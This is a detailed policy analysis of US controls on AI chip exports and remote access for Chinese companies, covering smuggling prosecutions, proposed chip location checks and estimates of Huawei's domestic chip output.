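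The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator cannot avoid the rule by putting 700 H100s in one building and 700 in another if it runs both as a single service.

This could be a problem especially for large cloud companies, which often run sites in many countries as one system. If sites in Tokyo and Frankfurt count as linked, a Chinese customer at each could use up part of the same allowance. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to restricted customers from the rest. A small company with a few isolated halls would have less trouble, because each hall could have its own allowance. Chinese customers might therefore move from large, well-known cloud companies to smaller ones, whose customers the US government knows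 less about.

### Later changes and existing customers

Section 744.24 also applies when a data centre changes what it does with chips it already has. Otherwise, the Osaka operator could avoid the control by buying its 1,024 chips for Japanese customers and signing the Shanghai contract six months later. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the operator, the owner or someone else, needs a licence before providing more than the limit to restricted customers, even if they had no part in the original export.

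Operators of data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat should matter to a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next chips. An operator with no plans to expand has less to fear, though BIS could also put such a company on the Entity List and cut off spare parts and replacements.

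Ninety days is also long enough for a large training run. By the same method as before, Tencent's 15,000 B200s could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in that time, about 50 times what the 758 H100s could do. Tencent could then copy the finished model to China within hours, whatever happened to the data centre afterwards. The grace period spares operators from breaking contracts immediately, but also gives their Chinese customers time to finish work in progress.

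Under a separate provision, suppliers have until 21 December 2026 to deliver chips that were already on their way when the rule took effect, if the chips meet the provision's conditions.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Operators with existing Chinese customers also have to consider BIS's disputed claims about the legal status of earlier deployments. For ordinary cloud services, the operators seem to have the better case, because BIS's opinions since 2009 support them and BIS itself described the November restrictions as new. Their case is weaker where a supplier built an entire site for one Chinese company, which chose the equipment and controlled it for years.

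The dispute could also discourage companies from applying for licences. An operator that asks to continue an existing service has to tell BIS about it, and BIS may regard the earlier deliveries as violations. The operator could stop the service instead, but it would remain liable for any past violations.

### The exception for recommender systems

Data centres do not need a licence to run "commercial recommender systems" for Chinese companies. These systems choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social media user sees. BIS considers them a smaller security threat than advanced AI models. The exception matters most to companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, which run very large recommender systems and also develop AI models.

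The two kinds of work can run on the same chips. A company could rent 5,000 H100s for video recommendations and use them to train a language model at night. The training would not qualify for the exception, but the cloud company would have to examine at least patterns of use to detect it. Recommender systems also increasingly use the same techniques as language models, so telling them apart could become harder.

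Even honest use of the exception can help Chinese AI developers. If ByteDance moves its recommendations for foreign users to rented chips abroad, it can use its own chips for other work. The exception still has a reasonable purpose, since requiring licences for every large Chinese shopping app would cost operators a lot of business for little gain in security. But the exception protects the companies best able to shift work between systems.

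### Licences for five more countries

BIS also now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement applies to any user and any number of chips, so a Malaysian university's supplier needs a licence even if the university has no Chinese users. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

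The rule has an exclusion for chips going to companies that are headquartered in the United States or whose ultimate parent is. Suppliers using the exclusion must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore keep expanding in Malaysia without individual licences, while its local, Japanese and European competitors have to wait for BIS to issue them.

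That exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. If the American company rents more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers from its Malaysian site, it must still comply with section 744.24. The table shows how the two requirements combine for a new delivery of 1,024 H200s.

| Who operates the data centre, and where | Who uses the chips | Licence for the country? | Licence for the use? |
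|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese company in Japan | Japanese customers | No | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | One company based in Shanghai | No | Yes |
| Singaporean company in Malaysia | European customers | Yes | No |
| American company in Malaysia | European customers | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American company in Malaysia | One company based in Shanghai | No, with monthly reports | Yes |
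| American company in Virginia | One company based in Shanghai | No | No |

BIS also threatens governments that tolerate evasion. It could restrict imports from their countries, require more licences for chips, downgrade their status in the export-control system or put companies there on the Entity List. These threats give host governments a reason to watch their data centres, but those governments may resent having to enforce an American rule, particularly if their own law allows the rentals.

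### What Chinese companies can still use

The clearest gap, shown in the last row of the table, is that Section 744.24 doesn't cover American sites, because domestic chip sales are not exports. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, that about 13 per cent of China's remote access to American AI chips comes from data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share. The centre expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000.

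The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a much larger estimate of Chinese use of US data centres. Rogelberg reports that the firm expects Chinese investment in this use to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At an assumed price of $4 per chip per hour, 60,000 chips would cost about $2.1 billion a year, and 200,000 would cost about $7 billion. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, although the firm may be counting contracts that last several years or the cost of building the sites.

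Some of the American capacity may have little to do with Chinese AI development. ByteDance still owns 19.9 per cent of TikTok's US business, which needs computing power for its American users. But now that foreign sites are restricted, Chinese developers have more reason to accept the risk of American surveillance.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. The Act would let BIS close this gap, but it has not become law.

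A Chinese company can use chips at several unlinked sites abroad and stay below the limit at each. Ten independent operators could each provide 750 H100s without a licence, for a total of 7,500. The company could use each site for different work, such as testing a new design or answering users' questions. Training one large model across all ten would be harder, because the chips would need to exchange results over slow connections. If the company joined the sites into one system anyway, they might count as linked, but the operators might not know about one another.

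Splitting up rentals would not easily replace the computing power Chinese companies rented before. ChinaTalk's central estimate of 1.03 million rented H100-equivalents would fill about 1,360 sites at 757 each. A single developer might manage a few dozen sites, but the whole industry would need a very large number of separate operators. Splitting rentals is most useful to smaller developers and for running finished models, which is work that divides easily.

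The rule covers indirect access, so it applies if a Singaporean reseller rents 5,000 H100s and passes them on to Tencent. But no one will apply for a licence unless the operator finds out who the final customer is. Operators also have to check a customer's ownership, though the licence requirement depends on where its headquarters and ultimate parent are located. A company that has moved its headquarters from China to Singapore and has no Chinese parent may therefore fall outside the rule, even if its founders, investors and engineers are mostly Chinese.

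Chinese companies could also rent weaker chips. Section 744.24 counts only items in the entries it lists, so workstation cards exempt from 3A090 should fall outside it, and a Chinese company could rent thousands of them abroad for inference. The H20 should also fall outside the data-centre rule.

Huawei could also supply its AI chips to some foreign data centres, though for now it has few to spare. American law may formally cover many of these chips, because Chinese foundries use American tools, but Huawei is unlikely to ask BIS for permission to install them in Malaysia.

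### Using models without renting chips

Using an American model online still does not appear to need a licence, since it is probably not an export and an ordinary subscription uses little computing power. A foreign operator that reserved 2,000 H100s to answer one Chinese company's questions might need one, since BIS could call that indirect access to computing power.

Some users in China also get around American developers' own bans. Markovic (2026) reports in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* that relay servers help them hide their location and reach American models. Some may train their own models on the answers, a practice called distillation.

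The rule also leaves Chinese developers a way to reach foreign users through foreign cloud companies. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, which any cloud company can run. If an American or Indian company runs a Chinese model on 10,000 H100s for its own customers, it needs no licence for that use, because it isn't providing computing power to a Chinese company. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that this use of American infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. But Alibaba could not rent 10,000 H100s in Japan to serve the same customers unless a supplier or operator had a licence.

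The rule also does not stop a developer from taking a finished model home, because the American limits depend on the chips used for training, not on where the model goes afterwards.

### First reactions

Chinese companies started to prepare before BIS announced the rule. On 12 November Reuters reported that some had contacted data-centre operators about reserving Nvidia chips abroad, and that a major Chinese cloud company had discussed whether to lock in capacity. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) points out that Reuters relied on three unnamed people. The companies worried that the scandal around Jensen Huang might help the Remote Access Security Act through Congress. Huang had admitted an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the company suspected of chip diversion.

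The rule affected business in South-East Asia almost at once. Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries there, and banks put related loans on hold, according to SemiAnalysis. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports the firm's count of $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December. Delayed projects may still go ahead once BIS issues licences, so the figure measures disruption rather than permanent loss. It also combines the effects of the two requirements, and many of the customers may not have been Chinese.

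SemiAnalysis does not expect Chinese companies to leave foreign data centres altogether. It forecasts that the largest Chinese cloud companies will double their leased overseas capacity between 2026 and 2029. It thinks Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and run them abroad, the reverse of what made most sense before the rule. Running a model is easier to divide among small sites than training one, and a model's foreign users are often closer to the foreign chips. But China's shortage of good training chips would make this harder to carry out.

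SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) also describes suppliers and investors as holding back from anything connected with China. That caution may deter business that the rule allows. For example, a data-centre operator would not need a licence to rent 500 H100s to a Chinese start-up, but a bank may still refuse to lend to it because the limit could change or the operator could take on a second Chinese customer.

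Beijing criticised the rule on 17 November and promised "necessary measures", according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). Singapore's government was more reserved and said it was reviewing the controls, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reports. Singapore has reason to be cautious because its companies need American chips but also earn money from Chinese customers.

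Some critics in Washington objected to how the government made the rule. BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told The Next Web he had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Other departments often influence export controls, but BIS will have to answer companies' questions about wording it did not draft, including what counts as linked or as a recommender system.

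Huang, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them. He called remote access "a feature of the last policy", not a loophole. He is right that BIS had knowingly allowed it for years, but his first remark also supports treating renting chips like owning them.

How much the rule restricts will depend on the licences BIS grants. The rule applies no presumption of denial to data centres serving Chinese companies, even for chips such as the B200, which BIS would presumably refuse to let those companies buy. Officials could reject nearly every application, or approve rentals as part of a trade deal with Beijing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes American policy as facing a choice between such a transactional approach and robust enforcement, but says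 a middle path is more likely. The first operators must have a licence by 17 February or stop serving their largest Chinese customers.

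## How many chips reach China illegally, and how are the rules enforced?

Smugglers may have brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, though the true figure could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. US prosecutors have since brought cases over goods worth from a few million dollars to $2.5 billion. BIS has few people abroad to check where chips end up, so Congress is considering a bill that would require exported chips to have a safeguard against diversion.

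### How diversion works

Diversion usually starts with a sale that looks lawful. A buyer in a country that may receive the chips orders servers and says they are for its own data centre. The buyer may be a front company that hides the real customer, or a genuine business that agreed to pose as the end user. The servers then travel on to China, often through a third country, with papers that misdescribe the goods or their destination. In other cases the first buyer is honest, but someone further down the chain resells the machines. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes much the same route in four federal cases since 2025, in which shell companies and false paperwork were used to move hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.

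Smuggling can yield large profits. A smuggler who bought a server with eight H200s abroad for $350,000 and sold it at the mainland asking price of about $900,000 would make about $550,000 before paying for transport and intermediaries. The mainland asking price has risen sharply over the past year, which suggests that smuggling falls well short of demand.

### Estimates of smuggled chips

The figure of 140,000 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Grunewald and Fist used public evidence, including press reports about smuggling networks, and estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because this method requires guessing how much smuggling went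 unreported.

The Financial Times took a different approach, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who knew about the deals. In July 2025 it reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had entered China in the three months after Washington restricted the H20. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that comes to

$1 billion ÷ $40,000 = 25,000 chips,

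or 100,000 a year at the same rate. This is not far from Grunewald and Fist's median. But it covers a different year, the newspaper gave its figure as a minimum, and those three months may have been unusually busy because the H20 had just become unavailable.

The US government does not appear to have published its own estimate of how many chips reach China illegally. Its court cases show that large-scale smuggling is plausible, but they can't be used to work out a total because they cover only the schemes prosecutors discover, and the values prosecutors give can include chips that never reached China.

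If all 140,000 chips were H100s, they would equal about a seventh of the computing power that ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies were renting. But smuggled chips are harder for Washington to take away than rented computing power. Reuters found about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen repairing restricted Nvidia chips in 2025, so owners can keep at least some of them working even though Nvidia services only authorised products. Nvidia has cited this policy in arguing that building data centres from smuggled products makes little sense.

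### Prosecutions in 2025 and 2026

The largest case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, and two other men with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China. Fox News puts the alleged total at $2.5 billion, including $510 million in a few weeks in 2025. At $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 62,500 chips, nearly half of Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024.

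Prosecutors allege that the men used false documents and sent the servers through other countries. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors also allege that replicas stood in for the real servers during US inspections, after the real ones had left for China. Liaw is awaiting trial, and no court has ruled on the allegations. The indictment does not name Super Micro and refers only to a publicly traded American server maker.

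The other main cases are much smaller.

| Case | Goods and value | Alleged route | What prosecutors announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | Servers with Nvidia chips, $2.5 billion | Front companies and third countries | Charges in March 2026, with a new indictment in December |
| Texas trading company | H100s and H200s, at least $160 million including attempted exports | False paperwork, to China and Hong Kong | Guilty pleas by the company and its owner, December 2025 |
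| California exporter | AI chips, tens of millions of dollars | Singapore and Malaysia | Charges against two people, August 2025 |
| Florida front company | About 400 A100s; H100s and H200s that agents intercepted | Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people, November 2025 |
| Order from a California hardware company | AI chips, millions of dollars | Thailand | Charges against three people, March 2026 |

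In the last case, the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that the defendants "sought" the chips. Conspiracy charges don't require the goods to have arrived, which is another reason the values shouldn't be added up and treated as the quantity smuggled.

By mid-November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 defendants in six investigations, according to a joint statement by the Justice and Commerce Departments (Department of Justice, 2026). The two departments also reported an eighteen-fold increase in export-control penalties over the Biden administration. That comparison covers every kind of export-control case, including the $252 million Applied Materials settlement over chip-making tools, so it doesn't measure how well the government catches chip smugglers.

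### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company that supplied computing power to Chinese customers, is now part of the Super Micro case. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

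Neither department has said what the inspection found. Jensen Huang told senators in December 2026 that Nvidia had blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes. That refusal would be a good reason to stop selling to a customer, but it doesn't show what was in the boxes or where the chips went.

Nvidia says it cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but Megaspeed seems to have kept getting its chips. Bloomberg found that the company imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the cut-off (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Both accounts could be true, because customers can also buy Nvidia's products from server makers, distributors and resellers. The imports do not prove smuggling, since a data-centre company can have lawful uses for chips.

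BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List in a filing on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. Applications to supply them face a presumption of denial. BIS cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that BIS did not say any diversion had taken place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and said it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026).

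In a new indictment on 8 December, prosecutors accused Shuwei Shao, a Chinese businessman, of financing purchases of Nvidia-equipped servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinating their shipment to China. He allegedly used companies he owned to hide who the servers were for. The US attorney in Manhattan said some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. The indictment also charges Liaw and one of the men charged with him in March. Oreskovic (2026) writes in *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* that this appears to be the first time US law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling. Megaspeed itself is not charged in the case.

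Prosecutors do not accuse Nvidia or Huang of taking part. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*). Huang testified that diversion is hard for Nvidia to control because the leak probably comes from its "customer's customer's customer". He has a point about resale, but Nvidia could still ask more of direct customers whose orders look too large for their known business.

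The affair has also caused a dispute within the US government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused the Commerce Department of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). The official timeline shows that Commerce did investigate, but not why BIS waited until November 2026 to list the company. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to protect a criminal case. Both the American and Singaporean investigations were continuing in late November, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

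### What BIS has to work with

Congress gave BIS $191 million for fiscal year 2025 and about $235 million for 2026. That money pays for rule-writing, licence reviews and enforcement for all dual-use products, not just chips. The servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly worth more than ten times BIS's 2026 budget.

BIS had fewer than 600 staff in 2025, most of them in the United States. Grunewald and Fist found that a single export control officer covered South-East Asia and Australasia, which include several of the countries in the prosecutions above. BIS can send agents from elsewhere, but one person cannot regularly visit every large data centre in the region.

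End-use checks are overseas visits meant to confirm that goods are where the exporter said they would be and that the stated user has them. BIS needs the host government's cooperation to carry them out. Singapore cooperated in the Megaspeed case, while in China BIS has to arrange visits through the commerce ministry. A buyer with enough warning can prepare for the inspectors, and a visit shows only where the servers are that day. If the allegations about replica servers are true, inspectors also have to check the chips inside the servers rather than just count the machines.

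Resale makes chips harder to trace. Nvidia may sell a chip to a server maker, which sells the finished server to a distributor, which supplies a data-centre company in another country. Each seller usually knows its own customer but not the later ones. Investigators have to collect records from every company involved, often in several countries, and can be unable to trace a chip any further if one of those companies has closed.

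A rented server may be at the location listed in its paperwork, but an inspector who finds 1,024 H200s in Osaka cannot tell by looking at them whether the user is in Tokyo or Shanghai. To find out, BIS would need contracts, payment records and the operator's account data, and even those might identify only a reseller. Under the remote-access rule, the same investigators therefore have to look for a second, less visible kind of violation.

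BIS therefore relies heavily on companies to screen customers and report suspicious ones. Its new licence requirement for five countries with a higher risk of diversion should help it identify more buyers before chips are exported, but its staff will also have to process the applications.

### How a chip could show where it is

Location checks could let BIS look for missing chips without visiting every data centre. Satellite positioning is a poor fit, since servers sit indoors and false signals can fool a receiver. The usual proposal instead measures how quickly a chip answers a message over the internet:

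1. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the answer took.

The signature shows which chip answered. The delay limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

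Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it can be no more than

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or in mainland China. The owner can slow the answer down but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a fast answer is good evidence.

A slow reply reveals much less about a chip's location. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes parts of southern China as well as all of Malaysia. The chip might be in China, or it might be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. Signals in optical fibre also travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, and cables rarely follow a straight line. The system would therefore need landmarks near the data centres. Even then, ruling out China would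 be difficult close to its border. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond.

The checks also depend on each chip's key staying secret. If someone extracted the key from a chip and put it in another device near the landmark, that device could answer in the chip's place while the chip was used in China. Doing this for thousands of chips should be difficult if the hardware protects its keys well, but a flaw shared by a generation of chips would make it much easier.

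A smuggler could also disconnect the chips. A single chip that stops responding may have failed or be in storage. If 1,000 chips sold to the same customer stop responding in the same week, investigators have a strong lead, but the chips may already be in China. Location checks are therefore better at exposing large thefts and dishonest buyers than at stopping a particular shipment.

### The Chip Security Act

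The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have protection against diversion. A revised version, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, would give the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow, "to the maximum extent practicable", reliable checks on whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination.

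Under the bill, the Commerce Department could require chips to report their location through signals of the kind described above, or it could instead accept inspections at the buyer's premises or statements from companies. The law's effect would depend on that choice, because a statement from the buyer adds little if the buyer is a smuggler's front company.

Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections. Rehman argues that they should be random or at very short notice, because a buyer who knows the date can move or replace equipment. This is a good criticism, given the allegations about replica servers. The bill would let the department order surprise inspections but would not oblige it to. Rehman also considers the bill's deadlines too long.

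The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software for its customers that estimates a chip's location from the delay in communication with Nvidia's servers. Measuring a chip's rough location therefore looks feasible, but optional software used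 by willing customers doesn't show whether the method works when the owner is trying to defeat it.

Location checks also raise security concerns, because any software that answers messages from outside a data centre gives hackers another possible way in. Some operators keep their most sensitive systems off the internet. Foreign customers may also fear that a location feature could later become a remote off switch. Chinese officials raised such fears about the H20 in 2025, and Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches or back doors. A location check does not require either, but buyers would have to trust the chip's maker and the US government not to add one. Without that trust, some might prefer Chinese chips once Huawei had enough to sell.

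A system that records only whether a chip is outside China intrudes less on privacy than one that keeps precise locations and a history of every response. Neither needs access to the customer's data or models. But the operator of even a basic register of chips would know how many each company owned and roughly where they were, information that competitors and intelligence agencies would like to have.

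The negotiated defence bill for 2027 includes language from the Chip Security Act, according to Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026). No requirement for chip location checks was in force on 9 December. A customer in Shenzhen could still remotely use a chip that passed a location check in Malaysia, so BIS would have to enforce the remote-access rule by other means.

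## How much AI computing can China build with its own chips?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these chips will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of what Nvidia's output will provide this year. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in the supply chain. About a third of Huawei's chips this year still use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before BIS restricted it or smuggled in afterwards.

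### Logic chips from SMIC

Huawei's Ascend AI chips do their arithmetic on pieces of silicon called logic dies, which SMIC makes using DUV scanners and multiple patterning. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 per cent. TSMC will improve too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC's density to stay about twice SMIC's until 2030.

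SMIC doesn't publish its capacity for advanced chips or its yield, the share of dies that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40 per cent of Huawei's latest AI chips were usable, double the share a year earlier. In August 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, the newspaper reported that three factories for Huawei's chips were under construction and that SMIC planned to expand. Both reports are old, and the second describes plans.

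Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a single defect can ruin it. If defects fall at random, then

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²).

Epoch AI illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone chip and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, 35 per cent of 400 mm² dies would work, 18 per cent of 665 mm² dies and 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies. This probably explains why Huawei has moved to smaller dies. The Ascend 910C, its main chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm², many of them from TSMC. The new Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm².

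The same assumption gives a rough idea of how much of SMIC's capacity Huawei needs. A standard wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm², of which about 50 would work. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million Ascend 950s this year, which need 2.14 million dies:

2,140,000 ÷ 50 ≈ 43,000 wafers a year,

or about 3,600 a month, before any losses in packaging. Large chip factories process tens of thousands of wafers a month. SMIC also has to make phone processors and other companies' AI chips, but logic does not look like the main limit on Huawei this year.

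### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million. On its figures, the chips that Huawei made in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million, leaving 2.8 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, and Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of the chips fail in packaging, so every finished chip uses up ten:

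2,800,000 ÷ 10 = 280,000 chips.

Some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left enough in the stockpile for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year.

| Chip | Estimated output in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
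| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

The total matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The split is less certain, especially the smuggled part. Epoch AI inferred that part from unusually high revenue at two distributors of Samsung memory and calls it "highly speculative".

China's own HBM comes mainly from CXMT, its largest memory maker, and from the smaller XMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. It forecasts 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Huawei will have to share that supply with Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese chip designers.

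In Epoch AI's model, Huawei would produce around one million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM, about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. That figure probably understates what China can build from domestic parts, because it leaves out chips without HBM. One of these chips, the 950PR, will alone supply about three times as much computing power in 2026 as the 950DTs with Chinese HBM. However, Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind.

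Memory should become less of a problem as CXMT expands. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power. By 2028 Epoch AI expects these ratios to be 11 and 9:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times as much computing power;
- 2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times as much.

Even if the memory makers meet their targets, the weakness of Huawei's chips will cancel much of the gain. In an optimistic case for 2030, Chinese companies would process two million memory wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM. Huawei would then make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, whereas Nvidia would have made the equivalent of about 100 million in 2028.

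### Chinese chip-making tools

Chinese toolmakers have made the most progress in etching, deposition and cleaning. Chinese fabs use machines from AMEC, Naura and ACM Research for these steps in volume production. Hwatsing has become the leading Chinese supplier of machines that polish wafers flat.

China's lithography is far behind. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion scanner from the Shanghai company Yuliangsheng. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, which produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even after a machine can print a good wafer, it needs much more development before it can print thousands a week with layers aligned to within a nanometre or two. Epoch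 AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Huawei plans to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking one logic die on another, which it calls LogicFolding. The method depends on hybrid bonding, which joins the copper contacts of two pieces of silicon directly. YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory, and much of the equipment for it is not on the export-control lists. The Dutch company Besi, which leads the market for one type of bonder, made 45 per cent of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 per cent in the first half of the year. Naura unveiled a Chinese bonder in March 2026, but that doesn't show that the machine works at high volume.

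Stacked logic is much harder to make than stacked flash memory. At the defect rate assumed earlier, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would have two good dies, compared with only 1 or 2 per cent of two-die stacks of 800 mm² chips. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't plan a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic in 2028, using a much denser process.

### Huawei and Nvidia, chip for chip

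| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | Trillions of 4-bit operations per second | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 1,979 | Not supported | 3,350 |
| Nvidia B300 | About 5,000 | 13,500 | 8,000 |

The Ascend 950 has a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H100. The B300 is five times as fast as the 950 with 8-bit numbers and almost seven times as fast with 4-bit numbers. The 950 also has a lower TPP than Huawei's 910C, which has 76% of the H100's TPP but two-thirds more logic silicon. Huawei has accepted a weaker chip that SMIC can make in large numbers.

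The 950DT does better on memory bandwidth, with more than the H100 and half as much as the B300. Epoch AI assumes prices of $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300. At those prices, the two chips provide the same bandwidth per dollar, but Huawei's provides less than a third as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar.

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next chips by several quarters and doubled the expected 4-bit speed of one of them (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*). *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the planned gain over two generations at sevenfold, partly because the design favours short number formats. These are plans for chips that are not yet on sale. Epoch AI expects Huawei's first rival to Nvidia's B200 in late 2028, four years after the B200 was introduced.

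### Total yearly output

Huawei's output for 2026 follows from the number of chips and their speed. The 950s each count as about 0.51 of an H100:

(1,070,000 × 0.51) + (430,000 × 0.76) ≈ 870,000.

This is close to Epoch AI's own figure of 880,000. It expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s, which makes Huawei's share

880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8 per cent.

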